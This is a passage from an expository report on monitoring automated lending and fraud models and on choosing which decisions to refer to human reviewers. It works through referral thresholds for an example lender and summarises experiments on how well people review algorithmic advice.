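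A few true outcomes can improve monitoring a great deal. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a second model's guesses at the outcomes of many new cases. The method then measures how wrong the guesses are in a small group of cases whose true outcomes are known, and corrects the overall estimate by that amount. Because the correction uses true outcomes, the method limits false alarms even when the guesses are poor, though better guesses make detection faster.

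Zhang and colleagues tested the combined method on images that grew gradually noisier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The model's error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm before the test ended. In a second test, on a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 for the combined method and step 530 for labels alone. Adding unlabelled data therefore helped modestly, but less than having some labels rather than none. In most of these tests, the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a lender that would have to suspend its model in response.

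The method would have two problems in lending. First, it tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record dilutes recent failures. After three years at a 3% default rate, it would take another three years at 4% for the average to reach 3.5%. Second, it assumes that cases with known outcomes come from the same population as the rest, but approved borrowers are not a fair sample of all applicants. A lender could meet this condition by approving a small random share of all applicants, but it would still have to wait for those loans to mature.

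## Decision theory: which decisions to send to a person

Our lender has to wait a year to learn whether a loan was a mistake, but it can ask a loan officer to check an application before the decision takes effect. Checking all 5,000 applications a month would be expensive, and many of them are easy to decide. Decision theory offers a way to choose which applications to check, based on what a mistake would cost and how much of that cost a check would save.

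### The reject option

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which describes when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Engineers call this a reject option. In lending, "referral" is clearer, because "reject" sounds like turning down the applicant.

In the simplest version, every error has a loss of 1 and every referral has a smaller loss, c. The system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. If c is 0.2, it answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when that probability is below 20%, and refers everything in between to a person. A probability of 88% leads to the same answer as one of 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. The probabilities therefore need to be accurate mainly around the thresholds.

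A lender's two kinds of error have different costs, and its reviewers make mistakes too. The general rule is to refer a case when the expected cost of the best automatic decision exceeds the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the errors that remain after it. Suppose a full review, in which an officer verifies documents and calls the applicant, costs 150 and removes 40% of the expected cost of error. For an applicant with default probability p:

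1. Approving has an expected error cost of 6,000p, and declining has one of 600(1 − p), the profit lost if the applicant would have repaid.
2. The two are equal at the lender's break-even rate of 9.1%, which is the cut-off for approval. The expected error cost peaks there, at 545.
3. A review saves 40% of the error cost, so it pays for itself only when that cost is above 375.
4. Approving reaches 375 at p = 6.25%, and declining falls to 375 at p = 37.5%. The lender should refer applicants between these two values.

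The five risk bands that the lender uses to track its applicants, each with 1,000 people in a normal month, give this result:

| Band | Default probability | Automatic decision | Expected error cost | Net gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Approve | 120 | −102 |
| 2 | 4% | Approve | 240 | −54 |
| 3 | 10% | Decline | 540 | +66 |
| 4 | 16% | Decline | 504 | +52 |
| 5 | 28% | Decline | 432 | +23 |

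The lender should review all 3,000 applicants it would otherwise decline and none of those it would approve. Wrong approvals are expensive but rare, while even in band 5, 72% of the applicants it declines would have repaid. The reviews cost 450,000 a month and save about 590,000.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reviews remove 40% of the error cost. If they remove only 20%, a review saves at most 109, for a case at the cut-off, and no referral is worth its cost. Referrals can pay only if reviews remove more than 27.5%, so a lender that does not know how much its reviewers improve decisions cannot tell whether to refer anyone.

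The calculation also counts only the lender's losses. Someone the lender wrongly declines may have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. If the lender values that harm at 1,000, the cut-off for approval rises from 9.1% to 21%, and reviews become worthwhile up to a default probability of 77%. Borrowers who default are also harmed, which is a reason to lower the cut-off again. The formula doesn't determine whose losses to count. It also leaves out legal rights to a human review, which may apply however certain the prediction is.

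Finally, the rule never sends a case to a person when the model is confident but wrong. If the credit-bureau feed fails again, the model might give a reliable applicant whose history is missing a 45% chance of default. That is above 37.5%, so the lender declines the applicant automatically.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best balance between errors and referrals only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The 2000 paper proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

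A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 40 of every 1,000 applicants it rates at 4% default. A model can rank applicants well without being calibrated. If it gave every applicant half their true probability of default, it would still do well on any test of ranking, but the lender would refer the wrong people.

Drift can spoil a model's calibration without visibly changing its scores. Suppose a downturn doubles the true default rate in band 2 to 8% while the model still predicts 4%. Approving one of these applicants now has an expected error cost of 480, and the lender would gain 42 on average by reviewing the case. But 4% is below the referral threshold, so the lender approves all 1,000 without review and forgoes 42,000 a month. The lender also cannot check calibration among the people it would decline, who are most of those the rule refers,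 because of selective labels.

Low confidence also reveals only one kind of uncertainty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. An ambiguous applicant resembles both people who repaid and people who defaulted, so the model gives a middling probability. When an applicant is novel, meaning unlike anyone in the training data, the model may still give an extreme probability with no evidence to support it.

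Deng (2026) argues in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that a score alone can never justify automation. The outcomes of today's decisions are still unknown, so without an assumption about how fast risk can change, the available records are consistent with any error rate. Deng's method makes that assumption explicit. Analysts audit a random sample of cases, including ones the system would approve. When the outcomes arrive, the method calculates an upper bound on the error rate and adds an allowance for drift that grows as the evidence ages. The system may approve a group of cases automatically only if the total stays within a set limit.

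On one day of Deng's test on past e-commerce payments, at most 2% of automatic approvals could be fraudulent. Of 6,643 audited payments, which were 15 days old on average, 85 were fraudulent, giving an upper bound of 1.91% on the fraud rate. With no allowance for drift, the system could therefore approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approvals. A drift allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day would have pushed the bound over the limit. Across the whole test, raising the allowance from zero to 0.05 points a day cut the share of automatic decisions from 84% to 5%.

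Audits also use up the staff time that automation is meant to save. At an audit rate of 10%, people had to review 23% of all payments. A rate of 5% provided too little evidence, so more cases stayed with analysts and the share rose to 27%. At a rate of 30%, it was 38%. Deng simulated the audits on old data. The drift allowance remains a matter of judgement, and setting it too low is dangerous. In a stress test where risk was rising but the method assumed no drift, the method authorised an unsafe group almost every time in the worst case.

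### Learning to defer

The 40% figure averages over differences between cases and between officers. One officer may be good at judging irregular self-employed income but poor at spotting forged payslips. Learning-to-defer methods try to account for this. They estimate the chance that the model is right about a case and the chance that a particular person would be right, then give the case to whichever is more likely to be correct. A doubtful case may stay with the model if people do even worse on cases of that kind.

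Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built a system of this type for fraud alerts, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. A classifier estimates the chance of fraud, a second model predicts how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly, and an optimiser assigns a batch of alerts at once so that nobody exceeds a set workload. They tested it on synthetic bank-account applications, with nine analysts and the classifier sharing the alerts about equally.

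In one central scenario, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.057, leaving all the alerts to the classifier cost 4.58 per 100 alerts. Random assignment cost 4.0, an earlier learning-to-defer method cost 3.63, and the new system cost 3.4. The gain over random assignment is useful, but the analysts were synthetic too. Software generated their answers by flipping the correct ones with a probability that depended on the case. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can find patterns of error that the researchers built in. Even so, in the scenarios where false alarms cost least, the second model was worse than chance at predicting when analysts would be right, and in one of those scenarios the system did no better than random assignment.

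Real records would be harder to obtain. The system learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. An officer at our lender who reviewed 200 applications a month would need more than a year to produce that many, and the resulting loans would need another year to mature. Declined applications would never have an outcome. *FiFAR* (2023), a public data set for testing these methods, also uses synthetic experts.

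Alves and colleagues warn that some methods train the classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep, which leaves it poorly prepared to decide the rest if staff are absent. They also note that sending the hardest cases to the best analyst can make that analyst's record look worse than a colleague's, so they suggest periodically assigning every analyst some cases at random.

A reviewer's accuracy may also fall during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, include each person's accumulated workload in the decision to send them a case, using fatigue curves based on psychological research. On several data sets, their method outperformed others that assume constant human performance. A lender could apply the same idea more simply by sending reviewers difficult files early in their shifts.

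### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Two experiments with professional analysts give some idea of what a review is worth. Both used past transactions from the same large online retailer, whose model scores every order from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders scoring below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the orders in between.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three analysts 200 transactions without the model's score and another 200 with it. Seeing the score cut the average decision time from 60 seconds to 45, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so 51% is about the same as guessing.

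In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used 500 transactions per condition, kept the real fraud rate of 15%, and let analysts escalate a transaction to a senior colleague. They also measured errors in money, counting a missed fraud as three times the value of the order and a wrongly blocked order as 0.8 times. This time, with the score, the average decision time fell from 79 seconds to 51 and accuracy rose from 77% to 82%. But the share of possible revenue lost to errors hardly changed, falling from 9.5% to 8.9%. The analysts blocked fewer honest orders but still missed about half of the frauds, which were the more expensive mistakes. Because the analysts always worked without the score first, practice may explain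 part of the improvement in speed.

We can roughly estimate from these results how much the reviews reduced the cost of errors. If fraudulent and honest orders were of similar size, approving everything in the review band would have lost about 13% of possible revenue. The analysts cut this loss to about 9%, a reduction of roughly a third. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers assumed that senior colleagues were always right, and a better automatic rule might have caught some of the same frauds. If loan officers also cut the cost of errors by a third, our lender should refer only applicants with default probabilities between 7.5% and 25%, which would exclude band 5.

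### Rare fraud and false alerts

Fraud is much rarer among ordinary payments than in that retailer's review band. Suppose a bank processes one million payments, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the frauds and flags 1% of honest payments. It therefore produces 800 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so 7.4% of its alerts are real.

Most alerts are false because fraud is rare, and catching more of it would hardly help. Even if the system caught every fraud, only 9.1% of alerts would be real. If it instead flagged half as many honest payments, the share would rise to 13.8%. Banks face a similar problem with money laundering, where, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), traditional rules can find most suspicious activity but leave investigators with many false positives to review.

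Reviewing alerts can be worthwhile even when most of them are false. If each payment is for 2,000, a 7.4% chance of fraud means an expected loss of 148. A reviewer who stops half of the frauds saves an average of 74 per alert, which may well exceed the cost of a few minutes' work. If each payment is for 20, the average saving is 0.74. The bank should therefore compare the cost of a review with the expected saving, rather than aim for a particular share of true alerts.

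### When there are too few reviewers

Our lender's rule calls for 3,000 reviews a month. If its officers can complete only 1,000, they should start with band 3, where each review gains the most. The lender can build this limit into the rule by raising the assumed cost of a review above the actual 150 until the rule selects only as many cases as the officers can review. At an assumed cost of 205, only band 3 is still worth reviewing.

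A monthly total can hide days with far more cases to review, though. In Deng's test on European card payments, people had to review 46% of cases on average, but all of them in at least one period in 20. Unlike loan applications, many payments can't wait a few days for someone to review them.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, which handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through.

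When six analysts worked shifts that followed the daily pattern of payments, 2% of alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. Spreading the same hours evenly over the day raised this to 52% and increased the share of victims' money lost from 12% to 27%. The bank in this example could avoid the extra losses by changing the rota, without adding staff or improving the model.

The best alert rule also depended on staffing. A fixed rule kept the same alert threshold and blocked the highest-scoring payments, while a flexible rule raised its threshold as the queue grew. With six analysts, the fixed rule lost 12% of victims' money and the flexible rule lost 22%. With three analysts, both lost about 32%, although 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 12% of the flexible rule's. Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how accurate the analysts were and how long each case took, and they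 applied the same rule at every bank, so the comparisons are more informative than the exact losses. They show that a referral rule has to specify what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time.

### Confidence, amount, reversibility and novelty

Organisations can base referrals on several kinds of trigger, each with its own blind spot.

| Trigger | What it sends to a person | What it misses |
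|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Cases near the model's cut-off | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Amount | Large loans or payments | Many small losses, including payments that someone has split to stay under the limit |
| Reversibility | Decisions that are hard to undo | Reversible errors that nobody reports |
| Novelty | Cases unlike the training data | Familiar-looking cases whose risk has changed |

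Confidence, amount and reversibility together determine the expected loss from an automatic decision, which is the chance that the decision is wrong multiplied by the amount at stake and by the share of that amount the organisation cannot recover. When a case is novel, the estimated chance of error may be unreliable.

Ignoring the amount can make a system look safer than it is. In Deng's test on European card payments, fraud's share of automatic approvals was about three times as large by value as by number. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) found a median payment of $0.007 among AI agents that buy online services. A $1 human review would cost about 143 times as much as that payment. Checking a single payment of that size would waste money even if it were certainly fraudulent, so people can usefully review only totals and patterns.

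Reversibility matters because it determines whether correcting a decision later would help. Pix transfers are final, and fraudsters often move the money on within minutes. In 2025 the official recovery process returned only 9% of the money in the claims it accepted. At that rate, a fraudulent Pix transfer of 1,000 would lose about 910 on average, compared with 100 for a payment method that recovered 90%. The Pix transfer therefore justifies a review at about one-ninth of the fraud probability that the other payment would need.

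Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, base the type of oversight on the consequences of an error rather than the model's confidence. They recommend human-in-the-loop approval where a person's judgement can prevent harm in real time, and human-on-the-loop supervision where occasional intervention is enough. They recommend on-the-loop supervision for financial fraud detection. That may work for payments a bank can reverse, but the Brazilian figures suggest that a supervisor who steps in after an instant transfer will usually be too late.

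In lending, a wrong decline is easier to reverse than a wrong approval, because the lender can still make the loan if the applicant appeals. An easy appeals process therefore reduces the harm from wrong declines, but only for applicants who use it.

Novelty triggers are the best protection against the failed bureau feed. Hendrickx and colleagues describe filters that can work with any model and that compare each case with the training data before it reaches the model. A file with a blank credit history would go to an officer even if the model's confidence was high. But a large advertising campaign could bring in hundreds of unusual but good applicants, so the lender would need to limit how many it refers. A sudden rise in referrals would also be a reason for system escalation.

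Our lender could reasonably combine these triggers by referring any file that looks unlike the training data, along with as many of the applicants closest to the cut-off as its officers can handle. The loan amount matters less because the lender's loans are all of similar size. The lender should also send officers a small random sample of the remaining applications, because none of the four triggers will pick out an ordinary-looking file on which the model is confident and wrong.

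## Experiments: how well people review the decisions sent to them

Our lender's referral rule pays off only if a review removes more than 27.5% of the expected cost of error. Experiments on people who review automated advice give some idea of what to expect. In lending, reviewers have improved on a model mostly when they had information it lacked, and have rarely done better than the model when using the same data.

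### Lenders who can overrule the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a randomised field experiment with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. All of them used a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018 the researchers gave half the firms a slider for raising or lowering that limit to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other firms saw only the recommendation. They could still depart from it, but less easily.

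Over the next two months, the firms with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the others. The gain came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. When several firms were competing for the same customer, payment got worse, but the firms with the slider also gained more sales orders. Some overrides that look like mistakes may therefore have been deliberate decisions to take more risk to win business.

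Even on the generous reading that discretion removed 13% of default losses, the effect is less than half of what our lender needs from a review. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because these firms probably relied on what they already knew about their customers, while our lender pays an officer to find out more.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together, varying how much information the evaluators saw and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the gain came from a small number of well-chosen overrides, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons were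 inconsistent, for example if it rated an applicant as risky but listed mostly favourable facts. Showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. Evaluators wrongly rejected fewer applicants without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

*1 + 1 > 2?* describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. The results suggest that reviewers need both a lot of information and an explanation of the machine's decision. Evaluators who had only one of these added nothing to the machine's decision, while those who had both significantly reduced the default rate.

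Handing doubtful cases entirely to people is riskier. In a randomised experiment in car lending, reported in *Rise of the Machines*, algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than the algorithm on risky and complex ones. This is a concern for our lender, whose rule sends officers the riskier applications.

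*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that a machine-learning model interpreted financial data much better than loan officers did, because the officers concentrated on a few striking signals, such as a large jump in cash flow. But they used those signals to decide where to ask for more information, which people do better than the model. This suggests that a review is more likely to be worthwhile if the officer calls the applicant than if the officer just rereads the file.

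### Professionals and a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In the banking version, the applicants were real people who had earlier received a small sum, seen it triple, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned.

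One group of professionals decided without AI. Another got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but its members followed the advice as much as the second group followed the fair AI's. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this preference but not bias by nationality. The generic AI led the professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

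The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use automated advice, rather than automation bias. But the results show some of both, because the professionals ignored much of the useful advice and still became more discriminatory when the AI discriminated. Their own preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

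### How a risk score affects judgement

How a lender presents a score can also matter. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 732 American laypeople to each estimate the chance of default on 40 past Lending Club loans. They scored the estimates against the actual outcomes, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm each arrangement closed.

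| Arrangement | Average score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm's estimate | 0.757 | 0% |
| People who saw the estimate, then learned the true outcome after each loan | 0.779 | 33% |
| People who saw the estimate | 0.802 | 68% |
| People who made their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise | 0.813 | 82% |
| The algorithm alone | 0.823 | 100% |

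The algorithm's estimate helped people, but no group did as well as the algorithm alone. Participants also could not reliably judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been. In two of the arrangements, including the one where people made their own estimate first, the more confident participants did worse.

A later experiment showed that a score can change decisions as well as estimates. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) studied 2,140 laypeople, some of whom decided on government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also made them less willing to lend at the same level of perceived risk. This reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

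If loan officers react the same way, their risk estimates could improve while they turn away more good applicants. Our lender would notice this only by comparing approval rates with and without the score for applicants whom officers rated as equally risky.

### Human–AI combinations compared with either alone

These results fit a wider pattern found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, but 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI.

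Two of the tasks illustrate the difference. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. People working with the AI therefore rejected more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

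Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall loss or gain, a possible sign of progress. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the earlier pattern again in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination was worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

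AI agents found these papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so the models it covers are generally older than the best ones now in use. Better models could make the problem worse, since people have tended to lower performance when the AI was stronger.

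These averages give our lender reason to doubt that officers will improve on a good model across all applications. They are weaker evidence about a small group of referred cases, because a model that is better overall could still be worse than an officer at assessing applicants whose credit history is missing.

### Why reviewers make mistakes

Automation bias can affect experts as well as beginners. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. A loan officer who sees "high risk" before opening a file may read an ordinary gap in employment as confirmation of that rating.

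People also reject good advice, as the banking professionals did. At our lender, an officer might override the model to approve applicants who write good covering letters, even though the letters have nothing to do with repayment. A high override rate can therefore mean that officers are catching the model's errors or adding their own. The lender can tell which only by checking what happened after the overrides.

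Reviewers can become less careful as a model improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed CVs with AI help. Those given the better AI read the CVs less carefully and did worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. This could be a serious problem for a lender whose model rarely fails. If two of the 200 files an officer reviews each month contain a serious data error, the officer could skip the checks for weeks without anyone noticing.

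Time pressure and incentives also affect how well people review decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI recommended whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then spoke to the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' decisions earned more on average than the AI's recommendations would have.

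The officers added more value when they had recorded information that was hard to put into a model, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayment. Each such indicator was associated with about 0.2 to 0.45 more profit per 100 lent. Officers added less value when they shared a home town with the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. Indicators of such conflicts of interest were associated with about 0.6 to 1 less profit per 100 lent. Officers also added less value during the busiest hours and around national holidays, and Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fatigue.

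Chen and colleagues did not run a randomised experiment, and they had to estimate what the AI's recommendations would have earned. They also studied only approved loans, so they could not count the profit lost when officers rejected good applicants whom the AI would have accepted. The officers' average contribution may therefore be smaller than it appears.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

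Ben Green, Chen's co-author on the loan experiments, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people cannot do what oversight policies require of them. Green adds that these policies can make matters worse by legitimising faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. Green would rely mainly on institutional oversight, which requires the organisation to justify using the algorithm instead of leaving an individual reviewer to catch its errors.

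This could happen at our lender. Suppose the board knows the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants but approves it anyway because an officer will check their files. If the officers mostly agree with the model, the check changes little. But it gives the board a reason not to fix the model, and lets the board blame the officers when an applicant complains.

An experiment at a large European savings bank offers some indirect support for Green's concern. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was risky. The customers benefited from their greater trust in this case, but it would probably have cost them money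 if the advice had been poor.

The usual reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works, so organisations should test it. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, supports this view. It cites drivers who successfully took over from self-driving cars and child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, but it also acknowledges that oversight often fails. In the writers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A policy brief from ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

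Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss Green's argument but keep a role for individual reviewers, who they say should have rigorous training and the authority to challenge the system. Training alone may not be enough, given how the radiologists and banking professionals performed. Authority probably matters more, since an officer who has to explain every override to a manager will soon stop making them.

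Both sides reject the assumption that adding a person makes a system safe. They differ mainly on how much a successful test would prove. For example, officers might catch 60% of planted errors in a trial week, when they know that someone is watching, and 20% a year later. A test before launch would miss that decline, so Green's objection is hard to answer unless the lender keeps testing its officers after launch.

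### Ways to improve reviews

Asking reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer helped in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, as the table shows. It also gave the best results in a parallel test on 1,156 people who estimated the risks of releasing defendants before trial. In that test, the algorithm's score raised people's risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Making their own estimate first reduced this difference by about 80%. Participants also got better at these initial estimates, apparently because they learned from the scores on earlier cases.

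However, this method uses up much of the time the AI is supposed to save, and in the loan experiment people still did worse than the algorithm alone. The method makes most sense for a lender's referred cases, where an officer may have information the model lacks.

The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis and did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's loan experiment. But in the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, and in the microloan experiment, explanations helped evaluators who also had plenty of information. Explanations may be most useful when reviewers have something to check them against. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes explanations that address the error a person is likely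 to make.

Another option is to give people and AI different parts of the task. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those in which both made the whole decision. This could be because researchers divide tasks that are already suited to being split, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to find out. Our lender could use the model to interpret the financial data and ask officers to verify payslips and talk to applicants.

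In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who learned the outcome after each case did worse than those who saw only the algorithm's estimate. Many of them started to predict a 0% or 100% chance of default, presumably because each borrower had either defaulted or repaid. Yet professionals in the European Commission study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Our lender could give officers grouped results instead of reporting each outcome. For example, it could tell an officer that 16 of the 100 applicants they had rated as 10% risks had defaulted.

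Incentives can reduce some problems and worsen others. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to judge its officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and conflicts of interest did less damage. But fatigue and reluctance to use the AI's advice did more harm than before.

Planted test cases would let our lender measure vigilance directly. Suppose it adds ten files with known errors to each of five officers' monthly workloads, or 50 files in total. Serious errors would then appear in about 6% of the files an officer sees, instead of 1%. If the officers caught half of the planted errors, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points after one month and 8 after three. At ten minutes a file, reviewing the planted files would take about eight hours of staff time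 a month. More frequent errors might also keep officers alert, as the imperfect AI seems to have done for the recruiters. The planted errors would have to be realistic, because officers would soon learn to recognise obvious fakes.

A second review could catch more errors, but only if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes. If each officer catches half of the errors independently, two officers will catch 75%. If both tend to trust the same misleading score, the second may catch almost no additional errors. The second officer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer. Our lender could limit the extra work by using second reviews only for overrides and a small random sample of other cases. The sample is needed because reviewing only the overrides would miss every error that an officer had accepted.

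### What laboratory experiments miss

Laypeople in an online experiment know less than loan officers and have less reason to care about the result, but officers would not necessarily do better. Green and Chen cite research in which financial professionals were more affected by loss aversion than laypeople, and another study in which experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts. However, the 2026 meta-analysis found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

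Experiments with professionals still differ from real work. The bankers in the European Commission study had to choose one of two applicants from a short list of facts, and they could not call the applicants or decline both. A bad choice cost them a few euros. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, but the experiment had no manager or sales target to test this. Professionals at work may be more careful because they have to answer for their decisions, or less willing to challenge a model their employer has told them to use.

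Laboratory tasks are also too short, and contain too many bad outcomes, to show how vigilance declines in ordinary work. About a quarter of the loans in Green and Chen's experiment had defaulted, compared with 3% of those our lender approves. Participants assessed 40 loans, whereas an officer may assess thousands in a year. Even the experiment with the credit-limit slider tracked outcomes for only two months.

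A lender can get more relevant evidence by running a randomised experiment on its own staff. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes one in which a judge received risk scores for a randomly selected set of real court cases. Our lender could show officers the model's score for a random half of the 1,000 applications they review each month. But if officers approved 300 applicants a month from each half, the lender would need about 11 months to collect enough loans to reliably detect a fall in the default rate from 10% to 8%, and then another year for the last of those loans to mature.

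## Field data and surveys: how deployed systems change and how firms watch them

Before our lender pays for monitoring, it wants to know how quickly models like its own go wrong in real use and what other firms do about it. There is little public evidence on either question, because the firms that run these models also hold the records. Most of the evidence comes from researchers working with old data, one lender that let outsiders test its model, and surveys of what firms say they do.

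### How fast models age

In 2022, Daniel Vela and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure model ageing in general, testing four standard types of model on data from health care, transport, finance and weather. Quality fell over time in 91% of the combinations of model and data set. This figure doesn't measure how much quality fell or how soon, which a lender also needs to know.

The loan records that Hand and Solozobov used are closer to our lender's situation, and their models showed signs of decay within a few years. But each researcher trained a model on old records and tested it on later years without updating it. Real lenders update their models, so these tests probably overstate how far a well-run model decays in use. They also don't show how many lenders run their models well.

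Our lender could estimate how fast its own model decays instead of relying on someone else's figure. It could keep last year's model running in the background, without using its decisions, and compare its predictions with the current model's as loans mature. If the old model predicted defaults just as well, the update achieved little and the lender could update less often. The comparison would cover only approved borrowers.

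### The monitorship of Upstart

Upstart, the American lending marketplace whose model tightened too far in the summer of 2025, had earlier allowed an unusually detailed outside examination of its lending. The examination followed a dispute over the model's use of information about where applicants had studied. In February 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart rejected this conclusion, and several US senators wrote to the company with their own concerns.

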